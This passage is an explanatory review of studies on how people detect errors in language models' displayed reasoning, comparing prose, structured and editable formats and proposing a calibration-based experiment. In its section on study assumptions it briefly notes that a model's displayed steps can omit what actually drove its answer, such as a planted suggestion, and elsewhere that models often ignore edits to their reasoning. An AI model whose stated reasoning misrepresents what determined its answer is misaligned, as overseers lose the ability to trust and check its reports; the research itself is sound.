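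The blood pressure check missing from the earlier CURB-65 trace is also an omission. A structured audit can flag it, whereas most readers would probably overlook a similar gap in prose. Listing the required steps may help readers too, but Park and colleagues did not compare layouts.

The experiment did vary the tone of the rationales. Compared with neutral wording, phrases such as "without doubt" reduced the odds that participants would report an error by about 39%, but their reported trust hardly changed. Asking people only how much they trust a rationale would therefore have missed the effect. Structured formats often remove words such as "probably", since a field that contains only the number 1 has no place for them. Removing these words could affect readers similarly, though the experiment tested only the wording of prose.

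Free text can also work well. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. They scored 72.5% when they saw the model's explanations and 48.5% when they saw only its answers. Even with explanations, they recovered from fewer than half of the model's mistakes. People also rated the explanations that helped most highest for clarity and trust, so preference and performance do not always diverge.

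Free text helps partly by exposing contradictions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. A format that puts conflicting steps next to each other could make inconsistencies easier to notice, while a summary that leaves them out would remove this clue.

### Clear rationales and useful rationales

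The best rationales for training a model may be unpleasant for people to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned four small models on questions about events that overlap in time. They compared DeepSeek-R1's rationales with summaries of those rationales, explanations written afterwards, and correct traces that a program generated by extracting the relevant facts. R1's rationales gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, and the program's traces gave some of the lowest.

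One hundred participants, 25 for each type, then read five examples and rated them. On a five-point scale for whether participants could follow each step without confusion, R1's rationales scored 3.46, the summaries 4.54 and the program's traces 4.84. For mental demand, R1's rationales scored 4.65 and the program's traces 2.31.

Developers who train a model on long rationales may therefore want to show people something other than those rationales. However, R1's rationales were also wordy, so their low ratings may be due to length more than a lack of structure. Bhambri and colleagues did not ask participants to find errors, and the *Graphionale* results suggest that the clearest-looking traces may not be the easiest to check.

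### Feeling in control and changing the answer

Finding a mistake is only the first part of correcting it. Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, built a system called Hippo that turns DeepSeek-R1's rationale into a tree. Users can add, edit or delete nodes before the model writes its answer, and the system pauses to ask for information it lacks. Sixteen participants used both the tree and an editable text version to consider personal dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of parents with cognitive decline. They rated the two versions on seven-point scales:

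| Rating | Editable text | Tree | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | yes |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | yes |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | yes |
| Confidence in the decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | yes |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | no |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | no |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | no |

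Comparing the tree with editable text is fairer than comparing it with fixed text. But Hippo's questions may explain much of the difference in control. Participants rarely edited the tree while it was growing unless the system prompted them for input. With the text version, only four typed in their own experiences or opinions, and one said they knew they could edit the text but didn't know where to start.

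Greater confidence is also hard to interpret because these dilemmas have no correct answer. The experiment did not measure how reliably edits changed the response as intended, and the tests on edited checklists and code traces show that models often ignore changes to their reasoning. One participant told the system that a friend tended to "gaslight", or manipulate people, and the response included advice about this. But this was new information, and an ordinary follow-up message might have worked just as well.

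Interfaces that let people adjust arguments have the same gap. *GroundWork* (2026) lets experts decide which of a model's proposed arguments to accept, but experts who control the written argument do not necessarily control the model's answer. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) makes this distinction explicit in its design for an editable conversation record. Editing the text on screen affects the model only if the system sends it the revised version. Even then, a deleted claim may remain in an earlier answer or summary.

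### What studies assume about the displayed steps

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Mothilal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 258 papers on language models from CHI, a major human-computer interaction conference. It found that 117 papers (45%) justified using the models by citing their reasoning abilities, often with little scrutiny. About 90% of the papers that applied language models relied on prompting, and 26% used some form of chain-of-thought.

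These figures do not show how many papers treated the displayed steps as the model's actual reasoning, since a paper can cite a model's abilities without treating the steps that way. The papers' evaluation methods are more informative. Most evaluations measured whether users found the output useful, and Mothilal and colleagues criticise the field for emphasising plausibility while ignoring faithfulness.

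Better error-detection experiments would not fill this gap by themselves, because they use planted errors to test whether people notice faults in the text. Someone could find every fault and still not know that a professor's suggestion had determined the answer. To detect that, they would need information from outside the rationale, such as the model's answer to the same question without the suggestion.

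### Separating structure from everything else

None of these experiments fully isolates the effect of structure. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same but added interactive aids, while Lim and colleagues removed the interactivity but let the content vary. *Graphionale* matched the content but changed the amount of visible text.

A cleaner experiment would present the same steps, in the same words, as prose, named steps and a graph. Each would come in a static version and an interactive one with identical aids, so that researchers could measure the effects of structure and interactivity separately. Half the solutions would be correct, and the results would give missed errors and false alarms separately. Participants would also state how confident they were in each judgement. The Brier score, which Conklin and North plan to use, can then measure calibration:

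Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the participant's stated probability that the answer is correct, and o is 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A participant who gives a wrong answer a 90% chance of being correct scores 0.81, while one who gives it 60% scores 0.36. A format that made people more confident in wrong answers would therefore do worse, even if they liked it.

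To test corrections, Conklin and North propose comparing edits with ordinary follow-up messages, using the same model and output limit. They would repeat each continuation, because a model's answer can change by chance, and check that the edit didn't affect unrelated requirements. Adding a version in which an executor computes the answer would help explain failures. A wrong result in that version would mean that the person had chosen the wrong edit or missed another error, rather than that the model had failed to apply the edit.

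Results of this kind are not yet available. *Glassbox* (2026) presents a model's reasoning as argument maps. It has so far tested mainly whether the maps reduce accuracy, and its next steps include a study of whether they help people detect planted errors. Conklin and North are evaluating their own workspace, and accept that a negligible benefit in well-matched comparisons would weaken their case even if people preferred using the workspace.
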